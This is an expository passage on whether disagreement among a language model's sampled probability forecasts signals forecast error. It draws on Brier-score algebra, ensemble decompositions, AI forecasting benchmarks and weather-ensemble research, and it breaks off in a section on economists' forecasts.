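# Spread among a language model's sampled forecasts as a signal of forecast error

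## Probability forecasts from language models and how they are scored

Language models can estimate the probability of real-world events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates at its next meeting. Researchers and companies have built forecasting systems around them, and the best now score close to the most accurate human forecasters. But the same system often gives different probabilities when asked the same question twice, because a language model picks its words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can lead it to different evidence and arguments later.

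One forecasting question from spring 2023 was "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?", about the large rocket that SpaceX was then preparing to launch. In a hypothetical example, a system forecasts this question five times and returns 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. Each number is a sampled forecast. Their average, 0.75, is the mean forecast, and their standard deviation, 0.10, is the spread.

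The spread of the five runs might help someone who has to act on the 0.75 decide how far to trust it. The figure would look more solid if all five had landed between 0.74 and 0.76, but it would deserve more trust only if forecasts with a narrower spread tend to have smaller errors once the outcome is known. Few researchers have tested this directly on yes-or-no events, so part of the answer has to come from theory and from neighbouring fields.

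### Questions, outcomes and scores

A binary forecasting question asks whether an event will happen and comes with a rule for deciding whether it did. Resolving the question means recording its outcome as 1 for Yes or 0 for No. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the Starship question as an example of the format. Yes required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern time on April 30. An explosion on the pad would have counted as No, but a breakup in the air after liftoff would have counted as Yes. The question opened on April 17 and resolved Yes on April 20.

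The forecast is an estimate of the probability of Yes, given what the forecaster could know at the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes this time limit in its definition, which allows only information available strictly before the forecast. The limit is hard to enforce when researchers test a model on past events, because the outcome may appear in the model's training data or search results.

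Most work on binary questions scores forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.75 scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a baseline for uninformative forecasts.

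Forecasters also get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event truly has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who reports 0.70 can expect a score of 0.21, while one who reports 0.90 or 0.50 can expect 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Even the best possible forecaster in this example can expect only 0.21, not zero, because the outcome is uncertain.

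A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, of 100 events given a probability of 0.80, about 80 should occur. If 80 do, the average Brier score on those questions is 0.16. If only 60 occur, the forecaster is overconfident and the average rises to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.50 every time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who answers 0.50 to every question in a set where half the events happen is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Calibration also can't be checked on a single question, because it is a property of many forecasts together.

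### How an automated forecaster works

The 2024 system of Halawi and colleagues is old for this field, but its steps are fixed and easy to follow, and most later designs still include them in some form.

A language model first writes search queries, some about the question as a whole and some about its parts (for an election, these include polls, campaign finances and economic indicators). News services return articles, and GPT-3.5, a cheap OpenAI model, rates each one for relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system drops those with low ratings and summarises the rest. The 15 most relevant summaries then go into a prompt with the question, its background and its resolution rule. The prompt instructs the model to restate the question, argue for Yes and for No, weigh the arguments into a first estimate, and check that estimate for over- or underconfidence against how often similar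 events have happened before.

The system collects six forecasts per question. Three come from GPT-4 under three versions of this prompt, and three come from a copy of GPT-4 trained further on examples of reasoning that beat the human crowd. The final answer is a trimmed mean, an average that reduces the effect of extreme values.

On 914 test questions published from June 2023 onward, the system scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd forecasts on the platforms that supplied the questions and 0.208 for GPT-4 without search. Removing the extra training worsened the system's score to 0.186, and removing search as well worsened it to 0.206, so the news articles accounted for most of the improvement. The system was well calibrated overall but tended to be too cautious, since events with forecasts near 0 happened less often than predicted and events with forecasts near 1 happened more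 often.

The largest change since then is in how systems search. In the 2024 design, one round of retrieval feeds all six forecasts. Current systems are mostly agents, in which the model chooses what to look up, reads the results and searches again before giving a forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system where several agents research the same question separately, and their searches can differ considerably within a single run. A supervising model then searches for evidence that might resolve their disagreements, and a statistical correction moves overly cautious forecasts closer to 0 or 1, because language models tend to give something like 0.6 when 0.85 is justified.

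Designers disagree about what to do with the differences between runs. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of how a planted fake article shifts forecasts, covers two deployed systems. In AIA Forecaster, ten agents run up to six searches each. A supervisor then runs up to three more searches on the points where they disagree, and replaces the agents' mean only when its own confidence is high. The system that xAI built around its Grok model for the ForecastBench competition reports the plain average of eight independent forecasts, with no supervisor or correction.

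Other recent designs structure the reasoning more. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, object that agents gather evidence in prose and then give a probability without showing how they derived it. Their system takes a base probability from a quantitative model where one exists, such as a model of price movements for a question about a share price. It then multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a factor for each piece of news that the model leaves out. For example, a base probability of 0.20 gives odds of 0.25, and news that doubles the odds raises them to 0.50, or a probability of 0.33. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the system had a lower Brier score on questions from the prediction market Polymarket (0.123) than an ordinary search agent (0.134) or the market's own prices (0.149). In Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the agent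 keeps a probability and a structured summary of the evidence, and revises both as it searches.

These scores cannot be compared with the 0.179 from 2024 to measure progress, because the questions differ and some sets are much easier than others. Despite the redesigns, systems still make several forecasts per question. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners of its bot tournaments aggregate several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap it at a minimum and a maximum. However, the sources of spread have changed. When six forecasts share one set of summaries, they differ because of prompts, model versions and chance wording. When each run does its own research, they also differ because of what each run found, so a spread of 0.10 may not mean the same thing in both designs.

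### How accurate the systems are now

Two ongoing comparisons test AI against expert human forecasters. In one, FutureEval, the forecasting platform Metaculus gives bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then combines the ten best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' into another, using the median for binary questions. Metaculus scores the comparison on its own scale, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

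In the newest results, dated December 1, 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, they still have an edge: four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so averaging across different systems helps only when the members are good.

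FutureEval includes numerical and multiple-choice questions as well as yes-or-no ones. In the spring, the bot team did better than the professionals on the numerical questions but trailed them by 2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from samples of that size.

The other comparison, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses questions about events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. It issues 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others come from templates applied to public data series, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The models are compared with superforecasters, people with a long record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters clearly beat the best language model in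 the first round (p < 0.001), and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found them modestly ahead in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025).

By July 2026 that lead had disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above them on the market questions. The institute strongly cautions that the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of forecasts for fall 2026.

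Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, is more skeptical. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams that discuss and revise. The company also suspects that some systems repeat market prices, noting that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A pseudonymous forum post, *The copier line*, adds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying would affect the spread as well as the ranking. A system that repeats a visible price will return nearly the same number on every run, so the close agreement doesn't indicate whether the price is right.

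Opinions of language models as forecasters have risen with their scores. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close, though he still finds the agents "sometimes too confident in their reasoning". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that specialised AI forecasters already equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. The tournament evidence fits rough parity better than a clear lead for either side. These comparisons are averages over many questions, so they do not help a user decide which new forecasts to doubt.

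### Probability, spread and error

The mean forecast estimates how likely the event is. Spread measures how much the samples differ and is known as soon as the runs finish, but the forecast's error is unknown until the question resolves. People easily confuse these three quantities because "the model is uncertain" can describe a probability near 50%, a scatter of answers, or a forecast that deserves little trust. Some hypothetical sets of five runs show how much the three can vary independently.

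| Five sampled forecasts | Mean forecast | Spread | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.95 every time | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 0.50 every time | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The score of a mean forecast depends only on that mean and the outcome, not on the spread of the runs. Runs scattered between 0.30 and 0.70 with a mean of 0.50 therefore score 0.25, the same as runs that all return 0.50. Five runs that agree on 0.95 can produce the worst score in the table if the event does not happen, while agreement on 0.50 may be exactly right if the event is a coin toss. Spread can still help identify poor forecasts if wide spreads tend to occur on questions where the mean forecast is poor.

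To be useful, the spread must also add to what the user already sees. The forecast and the topic both give some information about the likely error. In the data of Halawi and colleagues, the human crowd scored 0.149 overall but 0.240 on questions where its forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7. The GPT-5.4 system of Cao and colleagues scored 0.095 on Polymarket's stock questions and 0.252 on its sports questions, where the market did no better. If the spread were wider only because a question was about sports or had a forecast near 50%, it would correlate with error but give the user no new information.

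## What the spread can say about error, and what it cannot

The expected Brier score of a mean forecast has three parts. The spread directly affects only one of them, which is usually tiny, so spread can predict error only if it rises and falls with the other two. A little algebra shows when that could happen.

### Three parts of the expected error

Take one question and let q be the probability of Yes given the information available at the time. Nobody observes q, but it is what a perfect forecaster would report. Someone who reports a fixed probability p scores (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

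q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last step adds and subtracts q². *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the same algebra to groups of forecasts, where q is the share of each group's events that happened.

A language model's answer varies from run to run, so p is not fixed. Let m be the average answer the system would give to this question over endless runs, and let s² be the variance of single answers around m. The mean of K independent runs also averages m, but its variance is only s²/K, because independent deviations partly cancel. Its expected squared distance from q is (m − q)² + s²/K, and the expected Brier score of the mean forecast becomes

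q(1 − q) + (m − q)² + s²/K.

The term q(1 − q) is irreducible uncertainty, the score that even a perfect forecaster can expect. The term (m − q)² is the error that more runs would not fix, such as error from a tendency toward cautious forecasts or from a type of source the system never searches. The term s²/K is the sampling noise left after averaging.

This is a version of the bias–variance decomposition that Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat published in 1992 for models trained on different datasets. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the randomness can come from any chance element in producing the model, not just the data. The algebra applies equally well to random variation in a language model's wording and search results. The derivation assumes that differences between runs are unrelated to the outcome. Leakage breaks that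 assumption, because runs that come across the answer will move their forecasts towards it.

Suppose the true probability q is 0.3, single runs have a standard deviation s of 0.1, and the system averages ten of them. Sampling noise then adds 0.01/10 = 0.001 to the expected score, while irreducible uncertainty adds 0.21. Doubling s to 0.2 raises the noise term to 0.004, which worsens the expected score by only 0.003. If the model's average answer m were 0.5, that error would add 0.04. The user can estimate s from the ten runs, but not q or the gap between m and q.

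Published scores allow a rough estimate of how much sampling noise adds to a real system's error. In two comparisons on the same question set, single runs of AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182 and 0.1199, while the plain mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of s², so these differences imply a typical standard deviation of about 0.07 or 0.08 for a single run. The noise left in the ten-run mean is then less than 1% of its score. The formula also predicts diminishing returns, since five runs remove 80% of the sampling noise and going from five to fifteen removes only another 13 percentage points. The system's scores on a larger set of market questions fit this pattern, improving sharply up to five runs and modestly after that.

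Noise can also change separately from the rest of a model's skill, so a model whose forecasts vary less than another's is not necessarily better informed. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a model trained with different scoring rules as the reward, and splits their improvements in Brier score into parts due to bias, information about the outcome, and unsystematic noise. The version trained on the Brier score gained the most from better information and little from reduced noise. The version trained on a logarithmic score gained comparatively more from reduced noise, and two others became noisier, which offset part of their other gains.

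Spread could still be useful if it tracked one of the larger terms. The runs might scatter when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is also when q is near 0.5 and irreducible uncertainty is high. Or thin or conflicting evidence might both scatter the runs and pull their average away from q. Only in the second case would spread show where the system itself is doing badly, and a plain correlation between spread and error can't separate the two cases. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) found that forecasts of asset returns had larger errors where AI advisors disagreed more, but a baseline that always predicted no change also had larger errors there.

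### Why disagreement makes the mean better than its members

A well-known identity links spread to the benefit of averaging, but it is easy to read too much into it. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that the squared error of a mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of the members around the mean. They called that variance the ambiguity, which gives the ambiguity decomposition its name. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, write out the decomposition for yes-or-no forecasts by language models.

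Five sampled forecasts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.02. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16, which average 0.38. The squared error of the mean forecast is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, which is lower than that average by 0.02, the variance. If the event does not happen, the five squared errors average 0.18 and the squared error of the mean forecast is 0.16, so the difference is again 0.02.

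*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the full proof, including for weighted averages. Each member's error is the error of the mean plus the member's deviation from the mean. Squaring this and averaging over members produces the squared error of the mean, the variance, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero.

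A wider spread doesn't imply a better mean forecast, even though the formula subtracts the variance. The formula compares a mean with its own members on a single question, and the members' average error also differs between questions. Suppose the five runs had returned 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The variance would rise from 0.02 to 0.08 and the members' average error from 0.38 to 0.44, so the error of the mean forecast would still be 0.36.

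The opposite reading, that a wider spread means a worse mean, has slightly more support. The mean's squared error can't be negative, so the average squared error of the runs must be at least as large as their variance. Krogh and Vedelsby, who call this variance ambiguity, concluded that high ambiguity guarantees a high average error among the runs, but that low ambiguity does not guarantee a low one. For forecasts the guarantee is weak. In the first example it establishes only that the runs' average error is at least 0.02, when it was actually 0.38. It also applies only to the average error of the individual runs, and the user acts on their mean.

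Even so, spread tracked error fairly well in their experiment. They trained five small neural networks to reproduce a square wave, each on 160 of the same 200 examples, and the networks disagreed most roughly where they were wrong. In a second test, an ensemble that repeatedly added the most disputed of 800 candidate points to its training data learned the function better than one that added points at random. However, the target was a fixed curve without noise, so irreducible uncertainty was zero and all the error came from what the networks had failed to learn. When the target is a yes-or-no event, irreducible uncertainty is often the largest part of the error, and it can hide the relationship between spread and error.

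Later work on ensembles gives little support for using disagreement as a general measure of quality. Wood and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which Kuncheva and Whitaker compared measures of diversity and found that none stood out as the best correlate of combined classifiers' accuracy. Wood and colleagues treat diversity as something to trade off against the members' bias and variance, and object to maximising it for its own sake. They also stress that the 1994 identity holds only for squared error and a plain average. Many forecasting systems use a trimmed mean, or adjust the mean towards 0 or 1 afterwards, and the identity is not exact for either.

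### The confound with the mean forecast

Forecasts near 50% have larger expected errors and more room to vary than forecasts near 0% or 100%. Spread can therefore correlate with error simply because both depend on the mean forecast.

The mean of the sampled forecasts limits their spread because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Squaring a number in that range never makes it larger, so if the forecasts have mean m, the mean of their squares is at most m. Their variance is the mean of their squares minus m², so it is at most m − m², or m(1 − m). At a mean of 0.05, the standard deviation can be at most 0.22. At a mean of 0.50, it can reach 0.50 if half the runs return 0 and the other half return 1.

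The same expression gives the expected error of a calibrated mean forecast. If the mean forecast is m, a fraction m of such questions resolve Yes, so the average Brier score is m(1 − m). This is 0.0475 at a mean of 0.05 and 0.25 at a mean of 0.50. Calibrated forecasts between 0.3 and 0.7 have an expected score between 0.21 and 0.25, so the human crowd's score of 0.240 on questions in that range, in the data of Halawi and colleagues, is about what calibrated forecasts would get.

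Real spreads are usually far below the limit, but they can still be wider for forecasts near 50%. Suppose random differences between runs shift the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), by about the same amount on every question. A shift of 0.5 moves a forecast of 0.50 to 0.62, but a forecast of 0.05 only to 0.08. The spread in probabilities would then be wider near 50% even though the log-odds varied about equally on every question.

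A question with less spread can also have a higher expected error. Five samples that all equal 0.50 have no spread and an expected Brier score of 0.25. Samples of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40 have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, but if that mean is calibrated, its expected score is only 0.09. Sorting these two questions by spread would therefore rank their expected errors in the wrong order. Sorting them by how close the mean forecast is to 0.50 would give the right order, and so would using a single sample from each question. A test of whether spread adds information beyond the mean forecast has to compare questions with similar means.

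All this assumes calibration, which language models often lack. If an overly cautious model forecasts 0.60 when the right probability is 0.85, its expected score is 0.19, the sum of 0.1275 from irreducible uncertainty and 0.0625 from the squared gap between the two probabilities. The formula m(1 − m) would give 0.24. It overestimates the expected score when a model is too cautious and underestimates it when a model is overconfident.

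### Reading the samples as a belief about q

Many researchers who study uncertainty in machine learning give spread a more useful meaning. A forecaster who doesn't know q may consider several values possible. If the sampled forecasts are draws from that belief, their spread shows how unsure the forecaster is about q itself. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the intuition that this uncertainty seems greater the more widely the belief is spread between 0 and 1.

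Let m be the average of q under the belief, and write E for an average over the belief. The variance of q is E[q²] − m², and the average irreducible uncertainty, E[q(1 − q)], is m − E[q²]. Adding them gives

m(1 − m) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

This is the law of total variance for a yes-or-no outcome. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) use it in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* to split the total variance into an aleatoric part, from chance in the outcome, and an epistemic part, from lack of knowledge. They interpret Var(q) as how much the expected squared error would fall if the forecaster learned q.

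Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a merger will go through, and the regulator has already decided but not announced its decision. The merger has a 90% chance if the regulator approved it and a 10% chance if it did not, and the forecaster thinks the two decisions equally likely. The mean forecast is 0.50 and the expected score is 0.25. Learning the decision would remove 0.16 of that score, and the other 0.09 is irreducible. A coin toss has the same mean and expected score, but the forecaster's belief about the probability has no spread, and research would not lower the expected score.

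At a given mean, then, total error is fixed at m(1 − m), so a wider spread implies more removable error and an equal reduction in irreducible error. In the three-part formula, under the belief reading, Var(q) is the expected squared gap between m and q, so spread does track that gap. This makes spread useful for deciding where to do more research, but it adds no information beyond the mean about which forecasts will score worst.

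The conclusion depends on the forecaster being right about how likely the different values of q are. Otherwise, neither part needs to match reality. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that a variance split of this kind exactly matches the bias–variance decomposition, but it has to assume that outcomes are as noisy in the model as in the world. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) introduces a separate notion, epistemic calibration, for assessing the distributions behind such estimates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also note that variance behaves oddly as a measure of ignorance. A belief that treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely has a variance of only 0.083, while one split evenly between exactly 0 and exactly 1 has a variance of 0.25.

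A bigger difficulty is that repeated answers from a language model may not be draws from a belief. The model is asked for a probability, and the right answer is the average of the belief. An ideal forecaster of the merger would answer 0.50 on every run, so the spread would be zero even though 0.16 of the expected error was removable. Runs would differ only if the model relied on one story about the regulator in each run and ignored the other, so any spread on this question would come from a flaw in the individual forecasts.

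The amount of spread also depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising the temperature generally makes the answers more varied, and setting it close to zero can make them almost identical, but neither changes what the model knows about the merger. Comparing questions at one fixed temperature avoids part of this problem, but the size of the spread still can't be read directly as an amount of removable error.

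The belief reading is more plausible when each run does its own research, because more searching could resolve differences that arise from the runs finding different evidence. That reading still leaves out evidence that no run can find, such as the regulator's unannounced decision.

Ambiguous wording can also make spread a poor measure of uncertainty. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), language models given questions with more than one reading often settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so measures based on agreement showed low uncertainty. On questions with several correct answers, measured uncertainty rose even though the answers were right. These were not forecasting questions, but resolution rules create a similar risk. If every run assumed that a rocket breaking up after liftoff counts as a failed launch, the forecasts could agree closely while answering the wrong question.

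### Errors that every run shares

Some errors affect every run in the same way, and spread does not reveal them. *AIA Forecaster* attributes the instability of its runs to missing key information, relying too heavily on a wrong base rate, and the randomness of language models. Missing information or a wrong base rate produces spread only if some runs avoid the mistake. When every run makes it, the forecasts are close together even though they are wrong.

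Suppose one article makes the right probability 0.8. Runs that find it answer 0.8, and runs that miss it answer 0.3.

| Runs that find the article | Mean forecast | Spread | Squared gap from 0.8 | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.1625 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.2225 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.2025 | 0.3625 |
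| 0 of 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The best and worst forecasts in the table both have no spread, and a spread of 0.15 occurs with both a nearly perfect mean and a poor one. Spread is widest in the middle of the table, where the runs are evenly split. Whether spread predicts error across many questions would therefore depend on how often most runs get the evidence right. A wider spread goes with a larger error if most questions fall in the top half of the table, and with a smaller error if most fall in the bottom half.

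The design of the system affects how often all the runs fail together. If each of ten agents searches independently and has a 20% chance of finding the article, all ten miss it about 11% of the time. If they instead share the results of one such search, all ten miss it 80% of the time. For agents that search separately but are built on the same model, the rate is probably between these figures, since they tend to write similar queries and use the same search engine.

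The three-part formula treats runs as independent because, on a single question, they deviate from m independently. Across questions, their forecasts rise and fall together because they share m, along with any error in it. Aitchison and colleagues accordingly warn that a second forecast from the same model adds little because it closely follows the first. More runs give a better estimate of m but do not bring m closer to q. Samples from different models may share less of their error, though many leading models also make similar forecasts.

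Krogh and Vedelsby observed that a strongly biased ensemble shows little ambiguity because its members have learned nearly the same function. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate the problem with ten neural networks trained on artificial data. In a region where the true curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, the networks all missed the curve in the same way. Their disagreement was therefore low, and the standard method attributed the error to noise in the data. Disagreement also understated how much the predictions could vary, since networks trained on 20 fresh datasets varied more in their predictions than the original ensemble, whose members had all seen the same data. Similarly, the spread among forecasts based on one shared set of article summaries does not show how the answer would change with different articles.

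When a language model answers a factual question several times, it can give the same wrong answer each time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question and looked for cases where every sample gave the same wrong answer. Across nine models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of fully consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The team also tested semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. For one Llama model on science questions, it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were consistent, where chance would give 50%. Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on the consistent errors, because the team selected them for having no disagreement, so the lack of improvement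 with model size is the more informative finding.

When a model reasons before answering, disagreement among its samples may be a weaker warning of error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so that nothing else about the model changed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning switched on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems where fewer than half the answers were right fell by a factor of 2.7.

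Neither study involved probabilities of future events. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem either match or do not, whereas forecasts of 0.30 and 0.35 can share most of an error and still differ. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) is a closer case, in which AI systems in various configurations rank items by how they expect scientific measurements to turn out. Across tasks, higher agreement between configurations tended to accompany higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.56. On one cancer research task, however, agreement among eleven configurations was 0.90 and their average score was 0.27.

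Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates based on disagreement as a lower bound on the removable error, and checking for bias separately on held-out data, which for a forecaster means resolved questions. With language models, these estimates can exceed the removable error, because some of the spread may be noise that averaging removes. For example, when nine of the ten runs in the table find the article, the variance of the samples is 0.0225, nine times the squared error that could still be removed from the mean forecast.

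## Disagreement and error among human and weather forecasts

Meteorologists and economists have compared the spread of forecasts with later outcomes for decades, and their results suggest how strong a link between spread and error to expect from language models. In a well-built weather ensemble, spread matches error on average but only loosely on any one day. The link is weaker in economists' forecasts, and it depends on the variable, the forecast horizon and the measure of disagreement.

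### Why spread should match error in a weather ensemble

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small mistake in measuring today's weather can grow into a large forecast error within days. Weather services run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, and often make random changes to the model too. Each run, called a member of the ensemble, is one way the weather could turn out. If the members stay close together, small errors are growing slowly and the forecast should be more reliable than usual. Meteorologists call the link between the ensemble's spread and the accuracy of its mean the spread-skill relationship.

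In an ideal ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member. Suppose that, given today's information, tomorrow's possible temperatures have mean μ and variance σ², and that the n members and the actual temperature are independent draws from this distribution. The actual temperature differs from μ with variance σ², and the ensemble mean differs from μ with variance σ²/n. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is the sum of the two:

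σ² + σ²/n = σ²(n + 1)/n.

The members' sample variance, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, averages σ². The expected squared error is therefore (n + 1)/n times the expected sample variance, a factor of 1.1 for ten members and 1.02 for fifty. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give the same result under a weaker condition than independence. The members and the truth need only be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

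Even a perfect ensemble can show a low correlation between spread and error, as Whitaker and Loughe (1998) point out in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*. The spread estimates the typical size of the error, but the error on a given day is a single random draw. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1°C on half the days and 2°C on the other half, and the spread is exactly right every day. The correlation between the spread and the absolute error is 0.39. If the standard deviation on the less predictable days were 4°C, the correlation would rise to 0.56. If the standard deviation were the same every day, the correlation would be zero.

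Whitaker and Loughe expect the correlation between spread and error to be stronger where the spread varies more from day to day, and expect spread to be most informative when it is unusually large or small. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* examines whether the spread varies enough to justify the computation an ensemble requires. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that a prediction of error based on spread should be a probability distribution. A low correlation between spread and error in a language model's forecasts would therefore not prove that the spread is uninformative.

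### Ensembles that agree too much

Many weather ensembles are under-dispersive, meaning their members differ from each other less than their mean differs from the weather that follows. One cause is error in the model itself. If every member uses the same flawed approximation of how clouds form, varying the starting conditions will not reveal the flaw.

Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, studied ensemble spread in a small chaotic system that stands in for the atmosphere. The system has eight slow variables, each linked to 32 fast ones. The forecasting model tracks only the slow variables and approximates the effect of the fast ones, much as a weather model approximates clouds. For each of 300 starting states, the team created 20 versions altered by about 5% of the system's normal variability,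 then ran each version 20 times with different random draws in the approximation.

One of their methods fitted a curve to the effect of the fast variables and gave each run a slightly different curve, based on the uncertainty in the fit. With so much training data, the fit was almost certain, so the curves were nearly identical. The real effect varied widely around the curve, and every run left out that variation. Methods that added random variation worked better, especially when the variation persisted over time. Their spread grew faster early in the forecast and matched the error more closely.

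A match between average spread and average error can also be misleading. Dirkson and Buehner show that an ensemble can pass this test while its members vary too much from one occasion to the next. Suppose the best possible forecast of the temperature's departure from normal has a variance of 1 across days, and the actual departure varies around that forecast with a variance of 1. An ensemble centred on twice the best forecast has a mean squared error of 2. If its members vary around their centre with a variance of 2, spread and error match exactly, although the ensemble predicts departures twice as large as it should. Its spread is the same every day, while its errors tend to be largest when it predicts the most unusual weather. Dirkson and Buehner warn that adjusting an ensemble to pass the test can make its forecasts worse.

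### Possible outcomes and probabilities

Each member of a weather ensemble is a possible outcome, whereas each forecast sampled from a language model is a probability. If seven of ten ensemble members show rain tomorrow, the ensemble's probability of rain is 0.7. Each run of a language model gives such a probability directly. For a coin toss, an ideal ensemble of outcomes would be split between heads and tails, but ideal probability forecasts would all be 0.50.

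The weather rule that spread should equal error therefore doesn't apply to a language model's probability forecasts. The ten-run mean of AIA Forecaster has a typical error of about 0.34 (the square root of its Brier score), more than four times the estimated spread of its single runs. In a weather ensemble, a gap that large would indicate severe under-dispersion, but here most of it could come from irreducible uncertainty. Good probability forecasts express that uncertainty by staying away from 0 and 1 rather than by differing from each other.

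Ensemble members that can only be 1 (rain) or 0 (no rain) always have the largest variance their mean m allows, m(1 − m), so the probability forecast, m, completely determines their spread. The mean of a language model's sampled probabilities does not determine their spread, so the spread could contain extra information about error, although the weather theory does not guarantee that it does.

### Consensus and uncertainty among economists

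Economic forecasters usually predict a single number, such as next year's inflation rate, and many analysts have treated disagreement among their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1992; first published as an article in 1987) distinguishes consensus from uncertainty. Consensus is how closely different people's predictions agree. Uncertainty is how widely each person spreads probability over the possible values. Ten economists could all predict 3% inflation while each considers anything from 0% to 6% plausible, or they could make very different predictions with great confidence.

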